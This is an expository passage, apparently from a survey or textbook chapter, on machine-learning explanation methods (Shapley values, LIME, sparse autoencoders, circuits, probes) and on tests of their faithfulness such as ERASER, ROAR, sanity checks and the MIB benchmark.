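Removing the first input leaves $(0, 1)$, for which the output is still 1, so the first input scores 0. The second scores 0 for the same reason. The Shapley calculation starts from the baseline and restores the inputs one at a time. The input restored first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each input comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

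Suppose the function is a lender's rule under which either of two unpaid debts is enough for a refusal. An applicant with both debts wants to know whether paying off one would help. The removal scores of 0 show that it would not. A regulator might instead want to know how much each debt contributed to the refusal, compared with an applicant who has neither. An even split is a sensible answer to the regulator's question, but it would mislead an applicant who took it to mean that paying off one debt would get her halfway to a loan.

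A second function shows what the Shapley values leave out. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The table compares the two functions at $(1, 1)$. The gradients for the first function use $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, a version that also accepts fractions. The LIME row uses all four possible input pairs, halves a pair's weight for each input removed, and has no penalty on $g$.

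| Method | Score of each input if either is enough | Score of each input if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Removing one input | 0 | 1 |
| LIME | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Shapley values and integrated gradients don't differ between the two functions, so someone who saw only those scores couldn't tell whether one debt was enough for a refusal or both were needed. Removal does distinguish the functions, but its scores sum to 0 for the first and 2 for the second, even though the output changes by 1 in both. LIME's scores depend on how much weight each input gets. If all four inputs count equally, LIME also gives 0.5 for the first function, but if only the closest ones count, the score falls towards 0.

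The scores also depend on the baseline. When Sarpong and Commey move it to $(1, 0)$ for the function that needs both inputs, integrated gradients scores the first input 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they want researchers to report the baseline and similar choices along with the scores.

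Correlated inputs also complicate Shapley scores. Suppose two inputs are always equal in the data, but the model uses only the first. To find the output "without" the first input, one version of the calculation replaces it with a value drawn at random from the data. This creates cases that never occur, in which the two inputs differ, but it correctly gives the unused input a score of 0. Another version fills in the missing input with values that fit the inputs still present. This avoids impossible cases, but the second input now determines the first, so the calculation gives half the credit to an input the model never uses. This version could give race a nonzero score in a re-arrest model that ignores race, which is close to the mistake Rudin warned about.

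Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give a general result about this ambiguity in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with all the functions that a model might be, given its type and its output for one case. An explanation rules some of these out. They call it informative only if the remaining functions are, as a class, less complex than the original class. Complexity here is roughly how well a class of functions could fit random labels.

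By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if all anyone knows about the model is that it is differentiable. A small, steep ripple can give a function any slope at one point and leave it practically unchanged everywhere else, so the slope there reveals very little about the rest of the function. Shapley values are similarly uninformative about decision trees of unlimited size. Both become informative under extra assumptions, such as low gradients and curvature for the function or a small depth for the tree. A developer could also vouch that an explanation holds throughout a region around the case.

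The standard is strict, since an explanation can rule out exactly the functions a user is worried about without making the remaining class any simpler. A doctor who learned that asthma had lowered one patient's predicted risk would have learned something important, even if it didn't show how the model behaves for other patients. Günther and colleagues do establish that, without further assumptions, a score for one case guarantees almost nothing about other cases.

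### Disagreement in practice

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) made disagreement between explanation methods a recognised problem. The researchers interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Hardly any minded that the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales.

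Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest, *feature agreement*, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

*Rank agreement* also requires each shared feature to have the same position in both lists. The researchers then applied six methods to models for tabular, text and image data: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

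On a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. Feature agreement, the fraction of top-five features that two methods share, looked better, but it cannot fall below 0.6 here because any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three. On a model that sorts news by topic, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.

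For images, agreement between methods depended on what counted as a feature. The rankings from LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of a photograph, had a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.001 for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels.

Krishna and colleagues suspected that complex models are harder to explain, so different methods get them wrong in different ways. Koenen and Wright think the methods disagree mostly because they measure different things. Krishna and colleagues' results support this second view. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which both measure sensitivity, agreed consistently, as did gradient times input and integrated gradients, which both measure contributions. The strong disagreements among these four methods were between the two pairs. The methods also disagreed about logistic regression, which is simple enough to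 read directly, and in some comparisons they disagreed about it as much as about neural networks.

If Koenen and Wright are right, a practitioner should decide what she wants to measure before she chooses a method. The people Krishna and colleagues studied seldom chose that way. In an online study, 25 participants each compared five pairs of explanations. When they saw a disagreement, they preferred KernelSHAP 67 per cent of the time and gradient times input 7 per cent. They gave three main kinds of reason. In 33 per cent of cases they trusted a method's theory or its more recent publication, in 23 per cent they thought that LIME and SHAP suited tables, and in 32 per cent one explanation matched their intuition better. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful to the model.

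The paper's best-known figure is that 86 per cent of respondents, or 12 of only 14 people, used arbitrary rules of thumb or had no way to resolve disagreements in their own work. The other two proposed to measure faithfulness. In the later survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 of 34 respondents said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, which suggests that the difficulty has persisted.

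Explanation methods also disagree in newer applications. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) compared four methods on models that summarise news articles and found that they disagreed considerably, with LIME differing most from the rest. The methods agreed more when the researchers split each article into coherent segments. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested attribution methods on tables and found that none was best under all conditions.

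Some researchers treat agreement between methods as a sign that an explanation is sound. *XALIGN* (2026) finds that TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME can differ even on whether a feature raises or lowers a prediction, and it shows users where the three agree. Agreement makes it less likely that a result is a quirk of one method, but KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so their agreement is weak evidence. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree about them. This makes the choice of method matter less, but methods that agree can still all be wrong.

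The scores can also change when the method stays the same and the model changes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons and found that models of different types, such as trees and linear models, often got different SHAP scores even when they made the same predictions. Models of the same type usually agreed much better, although neural networks varied a good deal among themselves. Two models can reach the same prediction in different ways, and a faithful explanation should reflect that, so the disagreement isn't necessarily a fault in SHAP. But when a bank chooses between two equally accurate models, its choice also determines the reasons it will give customers.

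Methods that score training examples instead of inputs are split in a similar way. Some estimate how the output would change if the developers retrained the model without a given example, since actually retraining it for every example would take too much computation. Others look for examples that resemble the output, either in their wording or in the model's internal values. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared 12 methods from four families and found that they agreed closely within a family but not reliably across families. Methods based on shared words tended to pick up superficial features of the prompts, while those based on internal values seemed to capture patterns of behaviour. An example can resemble the output without having influenced the model, so whether a result shows influence or only resemblance depends on the family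 of methods used.

### Sparse autoencoders

Input scores show which parts of a prompt mattered, but not what the model did with them. To find that out, researchers have to look at activations. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, described in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), is *superposition*. A layer with a thousand neurons can represent far more than a thousand features if only a few are present at a time, because each feature can be a pattern across many neurons rather than a single neuron.

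A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those patterns. It is a second, small network that researchers train on the activations of the first, which they leave unchanged. Let $h$ be the list of activations at one layer for one token. The autoencoder first *encodes* $h$ as a much longer list $z$, and then *decodes* $z$ back into an approximation of $h$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

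The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so many entries of $z$ can be exactly zero. Each entry is the strength of one feature, and each column of $W_d$ is the pattern of activations that the feature stands for. A typical training loss is

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first part, the reconstruction loss, penalises information that the autoencoder loses. The second penalises active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the few strongest features. Either way, the autoencoder describes $h$ as a sum of a few patterns from a dictionary that may hold millions.

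These patterns have no labels at first. To label one, researchers collect the passages of text that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. To test the label, they have a language model use it to predict how strongly the pattern will activate on other passages, then compare the predictions with the real values. This takes little enough compute to run on an entire dictionary, which is too large to label by hand.

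A label that predicts well describes what activates a feature but not how the feature affects the output. The choice of example text can also distort the label. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which people interpreted the same direction in a language model's activations very differently depending on which dataset the examples came from. Even for arbitrary directions, the examples often seem to share a convincing theme. A better test is to strengthen or weaken the feature while the model runs and see whether the model's output changes as the label suggests. Researchers have edited large models this way with predictable results.

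The reconstruction also loses a lot of information. When researchers inserted an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4, so that later layers received $\hat{h}$ instead of $h$, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Sharkey and colleagues add that the reconstruction error isn't purely random, so the dictionary may be missing some structured part of the model's activity.

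Sparsity can distort the features that remain. A larger dictionary may split a "cats" feature into separate features for each breed. A feature for words beginning with "e" may not respond to "elephant", because a separate elephant feature already covers that word and sparsity favors using one feature over two. Someone who relied on the first feature's label would then be wrong about "elephant" for a reason unrelated to how the language model represents spelling. The features also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations had one.

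Newer evidence raises a more basic doubt about whether the model itself uses the features that autoencoders find. Madsen and colleagues, whose company sells models with built-in concepts as an alternative, cite a 2026 study in which autoencoders that started from different random numbers found different features in the same model. The study also found that autoencoders with random components did as well as fully trained ones on two common kinds of test. If several sets of features describe the same activations about equally well, finding a feature in one set is poor evidence that the model computes with it. The feature can still be a useful pattern to monitor or edit.

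### Circuits

Circuit methods aim to identify which internal components produce a particular behaviour and how they affect one another. The basic tool is *activation patching*. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". A researcher runs the model on both prompts, then repeats the France run with one component's activation replaced by its activation from the Italy run. If the model now gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris", that component carries information about which country the prompt names. The test does not show which components carry information that the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

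Each patch needs another run of the model, which is slow when there are millions of features to test. A shortcut called *attribution patching* estimates the effects from a gradient:

$$\Delta m \approx \big(h_{\text{Italy}} - h_{\text{France}}\big)\cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial h}$$

Here $m$ measures how strongly the model favours "Rome", and the gradient comes from the French run. One calculation gives estimates for every component, but these can be wrong if the output doesn't change linearly between the two activations. Careful researchers therefore use them to choose which components to actually patch.

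To map a circuit, researchers choose a task, treat the model as a network of components and connections, and keep those that matter for the task. Programs can now automate this step. Researchers then work out what each remaining part does, usually by guessing and then designing an experiment to test the guess, which still takes a lot of work. Finally, they check whether the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour, and whether it contains anything unnecessary or leaves out anything important.

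The components can be attention heads and layers, or they can be features from a sparse autoencoder or a *transcoder*, a similar network that predicts a layer's output from its input. An attribution graph uses such features to map how the model processes a single prompt. Its arrows show how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. Researchers usually add "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to capture. These nodes make the contributions add up correctly but aren't interpretable, so a graph in which much of the effect passes through them explains only part of the answer.

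Some components in a network act as backups, which take over when another component fails. As in the two-input example, disabling either the main component or its backup alone may change little, so a search that removes components one at a time can miss both. A circuit without the backup can then reproduce the model's behaviour and still be wrong about what would happen if the main component failed.

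Sharkey and colleagues reported in early 2025 that researchers had mostly applied these methods to tasks that were easy to study, and that attempts on arbitrary tasks had gone less well. Several published circuits were less faithful than they first seemed, and the measured faithfulness depended on details of how the researchers patched the model. A circuit could match the model's average behaviour on a task but poorly describe its behaviour on individual examples.

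### Information a model contains and information it uses

A *probe* tests whether a model's activations contain information about a concept that the researcher has chosen in advance. She collects examples with and without the concept, records the activations $h$ for each, and trains a simple classifier on them:

$$\hat{p}(\text{concept}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the classifier does well on new examples, the activations contain the information, and the weights $w$ give a direction in activation space that corresponds to it.

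A probe can accurately predict a concept from a model's activations even if the model doesn't rely on that concept. For example, the last layer of a pneumonia network might hold only two numbers, $a$ for asthma and $s$ for wheezing, and the network's output might be $-a$. A probe for wheezing would be perfectly accurate because it could use $s$, but changing $s$ would not change the predicted risk.

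Real networks contain plenty of unused information. Madsen and colleagues point to studies in which probes recovered facts about language with high accuracy from randomised activations, even though no training had led the model to store them. This is possible because a random transformation of a sentence can still preserve which words it contains, and a probe with enough labelled examples can learn the rest itself. The accuracy then reflects what the probe has learned. Other probes found features that were present in the representations of individual words but that the model did not use.

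A failed probe is also hard to interpret. Most probes look for a single direction, but some models store certain information in more complicated patterns, so a probe could miss a concept that the model depends on.

To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers have to intervene. They can erase the information along the probe's direction, or replace it with the value from another example, and see whether the output changes. In the two-number network, setting $s$ to zero has no effect, while setting $a$ to zero removes the whole effect of asthma. Real networks rarely separate concepts this cleanly. If most patients who wheeze also have asthma, the probe for wheezing may partly pick up the asthma signal, and erasing the probe's direction would change the output even though the model never uses wheezing. To separate the two, researchers need examples in which one changes while the other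 stays fixed, and these are harder to collect than ordinary labels.

The distinction matters less for some purposes, such as monitoring a model's activations for signs of deception, which Sharkey and colleagues discuss. A probe might respond both when the model is deceiving someone and when it is only reading about deception. That would make it a poor explanation of the model's behaviour, but it could still be a useful alarm if people can check the false positives and the correlation holds in situations outside the probe's training data.

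## Measuring faithfulness

A probe can give useful warnings even if it does not accurately describe the model. But a judge who wants to know why a model rated a defendant as high-risk needs an accurate explanation, and checking its accuracy requires testing it against the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading the explanation. People who need an explanation don't already understand the model, so they can judge only whether the explanation sounds right, which is plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject scoring explanations against answers written by people, because an accurate explanation of a model's mistake would score badly. An accurate explanation of the asthma term, for example, would conflict with medical opinion.

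Helping people do better at a task doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights more and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

Jacovi and Goldberg also think faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so it will always be wrong for some inputs, and one counterexample therefore proves little. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models and tasks, or for particular kinds of input, and to decide whether that is enough for the purpose.

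Jacovi and Goldberg found that the existing tests relied on three assumptions. The first is that two models with the same outputs must reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. The second is that similar inputs with similar outputs should get similar explanations. The third is that each part of the input contributes independently of the others, so removing the most important parts should change the output most. They don't endorse the third assumption, and it is false for the two-input function in the previous section, but the most common tests still depend on it.

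### Removing inputs

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. They proposed two measures of faithfulness. Let $x$ be the text, $r$ the tokens that the explanation picks out, and $m(x)_j$ the probability that the model gives to its original prediction $j$. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

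$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the chosen tokens are removed, so a high score is good. Sufficiency is the fall when only those tokens are kept, so a low score is good, despite the name. Suppose a model gives a 90 per cent probability that a film review is positive. If the probability is 30 per cent without the chosen tokens and 85 per cent with only those tokens, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05.

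Most methods score every token, so someone has to decide how many tokens count as the explanation. DeYoung and colleagues tried the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and averaged the results. The table shows their figures for film reviews. "Attention" refers to the weights that the model uses to combine its representations of the tokens.

| Source of the scores | Agreement with people's markings | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
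|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random numbers | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with the passages people had marked, but LIME did best on both measures of faithfulness, so a researcher who chose a method by its agreement with people would have passed over LIME. The random scores are a useful baseline because deleting any words tends to lower a model's confidence. On a dataset of sentence pairs, attention had a sufficiency of 0.583, worse than the 0.487 for random scores, although its comprehensiveness was slightly better than random.

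An explanation can also get a perfect score on one measure and the worst possible score on the other. For example, an explanation of the earlier function, for which either input is enough, might name only $x_1$ at the point $(1, 1)$. Keeping $x_1$ and setting the other input to 0 leaves the output at 1, so sufficiency is $1 - 1 = 0$, a perfect score. Removing $x_1$ also leaves the output at 1, so comprehensiveness is $1 - 1 = 0$, the worst score possible here. Both scores are correct, since $x_1$ is enough to produce the output but isn't necessary for it.

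The same explanation gets the opposite results for the function that needs both inputs. The output is 0 whether we keep only $x_1$ or remove it, so both scores are 1, which is the best possible comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency. An explanation that includes both inputs gets perfect scores on both measures for both functions. The refused applicant therefore can't tell from perfect scores whether one unpaid debt was enough for the refusal or it took two.

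### Inputs unlike the training data

In removal tests, as in explanations that work by removal, a network's confidence may fall simply because the damaged input is unusual. Training adjusts a network until its outputs are right for examples like those in the training data, but it does very little to determine the output for a photograph full of grey pixels or a review cut down to four words. These inputs are out-of-distribution, and they become more unusual as the test removes more.

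Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They started with a network that correctly classified 76.68 per cent of the test photographs in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed, and most of the original fall occurred because the damaged images were unfamiliar to the first network.

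Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each damaged dataset. Hooker and colleagues trained five each time.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal. A good ranking should do more damage than a random one.

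Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three sets of photographs. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random removal at any level, and no better than a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Without retraining, all three methods had appeared to work. SmoothGrad also did no better than random removal, but two variants of it did far better. One averages the squared gradients from the noisy copies, and the other takes the variance of the gradients.

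Although retraining solves one problem, it means that the test is run on different networks from the one the method explained. *GANMEX* (2020) criticizes ROAR on these grounds, arguing that it mainly measures how well a method finds the important features of a dataset.

A toy example from Hooker and colleagues illustrates the difference, although they used it to argue for retraining. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which depended on the label. All 16 also contained the same large random disturbance, in different proportions. They considered the worst possible ranking to be one that put the other 12 features first. When they removed those 12 without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, accuracy held up until they began removing the four informative features.

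They concluded that the test without retraining had wrongly given a terrible ranking a good score. But the 12 features were useful to the original model because they reveal the size of the disturbance, which the model can subtract from the four features that depend on the label. A retrained model can remove the disturbance by comparing those four features with one another. So the 12 features were unnecessary for the task, but the original model very probably relied on them, and a faithful explanation of that model should give them some weight.

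ROAR can also miss features that duplicate each other, since accuracy may not fall until every copy is removed. Hooker and colleagues tested several levels of removal partly in the hope of catching this sudden drop.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a different weakness in ROAR. They processed finished maps of pixel scores with operations that used neither the model nor the data. Such an operation can't add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR score. They traced this to a bias towards blurry maps, and found the same bias in a variant called ROAD.

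*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that networks retrained on small photographs kept their full accuracy until the 70 per cent of pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients had been removed. Another method did much better, and smoothing its maps raised its score to about the level of the best methods. This is probably because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can work out what is missing when a speckled map is used to remove scattered pixels, but not as easily when a blurry map is used to remove a whole patch. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, so some of that success may be due to the shape of the maps.

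### Randomised weights

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turns this idea into two tests for saliency maps, which are pictures that show each pixel's score.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* describes two tests of whether a saliency map depends on what a network has learned. The first replaces the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and measures after each step how similar the recomputed map is to the original. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method's maps hardly change, they can't be describing anything the network learned from the labels.

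The plain gradient and GradCAM, which uses a late layer of the network to highlight regions of an image, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed. Their maps stayed the same even when every weight was random, and closely resembled the output of an edge detector.

The maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, so they looked right. But the ranking of the pixels by signed score lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives because these methods multiply by the input. In an image of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero and the digit stands out whatever the weights are.

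Failing the randomisation test is more informative than passing it. A method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass, because new weights would give new noise. The plain gradient also passes, but it did no better than random removal in Hooker and colleagues' experiments. Conversely, the best ROAR scores on their bird photographs came from squared and variance versions of guided backpropagation, whose basic form fails the randomisation test. This makes sense if a bird's outline helps identify its species, since a method can find outlines without using anything the network has learned.

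The test has had a mixed reception. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that left the gradients unmodified during backpropagation was sensitive to random weights, which agrees with the original findings.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) suggests that the result depends on the images. It used pictures that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps differed from those of a random network, so it passed the check. A map of a single object might look much the same for any network because there is nothing else in the picture to highlight. On this evidence, the original failure shows that guided backpropagation can be insensitive to the model, but not that it always is.

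### Planted cues

Jacovi and Goldberg wrote that researchers could not obtain correct answers for faithfulness. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) obtained them for one part of a model's behaviour by training that behaviour into the model. They took three two-label datasets of film reviews and online comments and added about 20 per cent more examples, in which made-up tokens determined the label. They then trained a network on the mixture and checked whether explanation methods ranked those tokens highest.

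They used three kinds of cue. The simplest was a single token that always went with the same label. In the second, a token determined the label only if another special token was also present. In the third, two tokens appeared together and their order determined the label. These cues imitate a known fault in real models, which learn to rely on phrases such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of a review.

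The method works only if the network uses the cue. To check, Bastings and colleagues built a test set in which every example contained a cue. Networks trained on the mixture got at least 99.7 per cent right, while those trained on the original data got 50 per cent, the same as guessing. So the networks trained on the mixture had learned the cue and needed it to classify the test examples.

This check is weaker for two-token cues. Both tokens appear in every test example, so a network that used only one of them could still score 100 per cent. Bastings and colleagues tried to prevent this by scattering single special tokens through the ordinary training examples, where they predicted nothing, but the test set doesn't show whether that worked.

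The main measure is precision, the share of the cue's $k$ tokens that appear among the $k$ highest-ranked tokens, averaged over the test examples $D$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{cue}(x)|}{k}$$

The table shows some of the results for short film-review sentences. An LSTM is an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time, and BERT is an early transformer. A token's gradient is a list of numbers, and the methods in the first two rows differ only in how they turn that list into one score.

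| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, overall size (L2 norm) | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, plain average | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder token as baseline | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

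Gradient times input was the best of these methods for the LSTM and the worst for BERT. The size of the gradient was nearly perfect for BERT but found only about half of each ordered pair in the LSTM. Averaging the gradient's entries gave poor results for both networks, probably because positive and negative entries cancel out. Another team had averaged the gradients on BERT and found single-token cues only 12 to 13 per cent of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to the averaging.

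Results like these support the view that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Calling gradient times input faithful or unfaithful makes little sense without saying which network it explains. A developer can also plant the kind of cue she is worried about in her own data and choose the method that finds it.

The procedure can't show that the same method would find other kinds of reason. The cues were all artificial tokens perfectly linked to the label, whereas real cues are often weaker, overlap and involve more than a few words. The scores also cover only the top of the ranking, and even a ranking with a perfect score doesn't reveal the rule, because someone who sees two highlighted tokens can't tell that their order matters. Bastings and colleagues trained each model once and tested only English text with two possible labels.

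### Interventions on internal parts

Circuits need a different test because they describe components inside the network. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark of four tasks to compare methods for finding them. In one task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives an apple to someone, and the model has to supply "Mary". Let $m$ measure how strongly the model favours one answer over another. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a full network $N$ is

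$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the value when the researchers have replaced the activations of everything outside the circuit, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the value when they have replaced all of them. If the full network favours the answer by 5, the circuit alone by 4 and the network with everything replaced by 1, then

$$f = \frac{4 - 1}{5 - 1} = 0.75$$

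so the circuit accounts for three quarters of the effect.

As in activation patching, the replacement values come from a run on a second input. This avoids part of the out-of-distribution problem, because each component only takes a value it would have for some real input. The combination of values can still be one that no real input produces, since some activations come from one input and the rest from another.

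The ratio can also exceed 1. Some components work against the answer, and a circuit that left them out might favour the answer by 6, which gives a ratio of 1.25. This is fine for someone who wants to know which components help with the task, but it is an error for someone who wants to reproduce what the network does. Mueller and colleagues therefore plot $f$ against circuit size, for circuits that contain from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the network's connections, and compute two scores. One is the area under the curve, which rewards ratios above 1. The other is the area between the curve and the line $f = 1$, which penalises them and is best at 0.

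On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, random circuits had a distance of 0.75, and several methods reduced it to 0.02 or 0.03. On difficult school science questions in the larger Llama 3.1, the best method reached 0.18, compared with 0.74 for random circuits. The best method overall was a version of attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps, as integrated gradients does.

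A good ratio doesn't guarantee that a method finds the true circuit. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to perform the Mary and John task with a circuit they knew in advance, and measured how well each method ranked that circuit's connections above the others. The best method had an AUC of 0.81. Exact activation patching, which had the lowest distance on GPT-2 Small, reached only 0.28, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The researchers suggest that it was run on too few examples because it is slow, and that the effect of removing one connection at a time poorly predicts the effect of removing many together.

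A second part of the benchmark tests claims about what an internal value represents. Suppose someone claims that a group of features in a language model represents whether to carry a one when adding. Mueller and colleagues give the model 17 + 25, which requires a carry, and then replace those features with their values from 30 + 47, which doesn't. If the claim is right, the model should now output 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

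On carrying, the best method averaged only 54 per cent across the layers of Llama 3.1 and did no better than chance on another model. Either these models don't add by carrying, or they store the carry in a form that the methods can't detect.

High scores also need careful interpretation. In some layers, swapping the entire list of activations gave the predicted answer every time in a multiple-choice task, which shows only that the list contained the answer somewhere. Better tests include swaps that should leave the output unchanged. For instance, swapping a feature that records a city's continent should change the answer to a question about the continent but not to one about its language. On a set of such questions, swapping the entire list scored about 50 per cent on average.

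In the same tests, Mueller and colleagues searched publicly available sparse autoencoders for the features that best matched a known variable. These features generally did no better than single neurons. When the variable was a city's continent, autoencoder features in Gemma 2 averaged 64 per cent and neurons averaged 66 per cent. A method that learns new directions for each variable reached 75 per cent, but it has an advantage because it trains those directions to score well on this test.

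### An impossibility theorem

Even a perfectly computed attribution may not answer the user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for a class of methods that includes integrated gradients and SHAP. These methods are *complete*, meaning that their scores sum to the whole change in output from the baseline. They are also *linear*, which here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

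Models with one feature show the problem. Suppose the output is 1 when the feature is at its baseline of 0, and 5 at the applicant's value of 2. Completeness then requires the feature's score to be $5 - 1 = 4$. One such model is a straight line that reaches 7 when the feature is 3. Another rises to 7 when the feature is 1, then falls steadily, passing through 5 at 2 and reaching 3 at 3. The feature gets the same score in both models, but raising it would help the applicant under the first and hurt her under the second. The gradient at her value distinguishes the models, since it is +2 for the first and −2 for the second. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, because one of these curves can be a term in a larger sum.

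Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a choice between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. They judge a rule for choosing between them by its success on the least favourable model that fits each hypothesis. Someone who ignored the scores and picked "falls" with probability $p$ would be right with probability $p$ when the output falls and $1 - p$ when it rises, and these two probabilities add up to 1. The theorem implies that no rule using only a complete and linear attribution is guaranteed to beat such guessing. The same holds for whether the model responds to a feature at all, so a score of zero doesn't show that the feature has no effect.

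The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around the case and the baseline extends beyond the range the user is asking about. The second is that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with many different behaviours further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe them correctly.

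A method could fail this standard and still work well on the models people use, because the guarantee has to cover every model in the family, including strange ones that training would never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues respond to this objection with evidence about average performance, reporting that these methods also often gave wrong answers for simple polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images. Günther and colleagues' result on informative explanations suggests another way around the problem, which is to establish limits on how sharply the model can bend.

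Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For example, a hospital could change the asthma entry in a patient's record and see how the output changes. This takes more computation, and large changes can create out-of-distribution inputs, but the user can answer their question from the outputs.

### Several explanations that pass the same test

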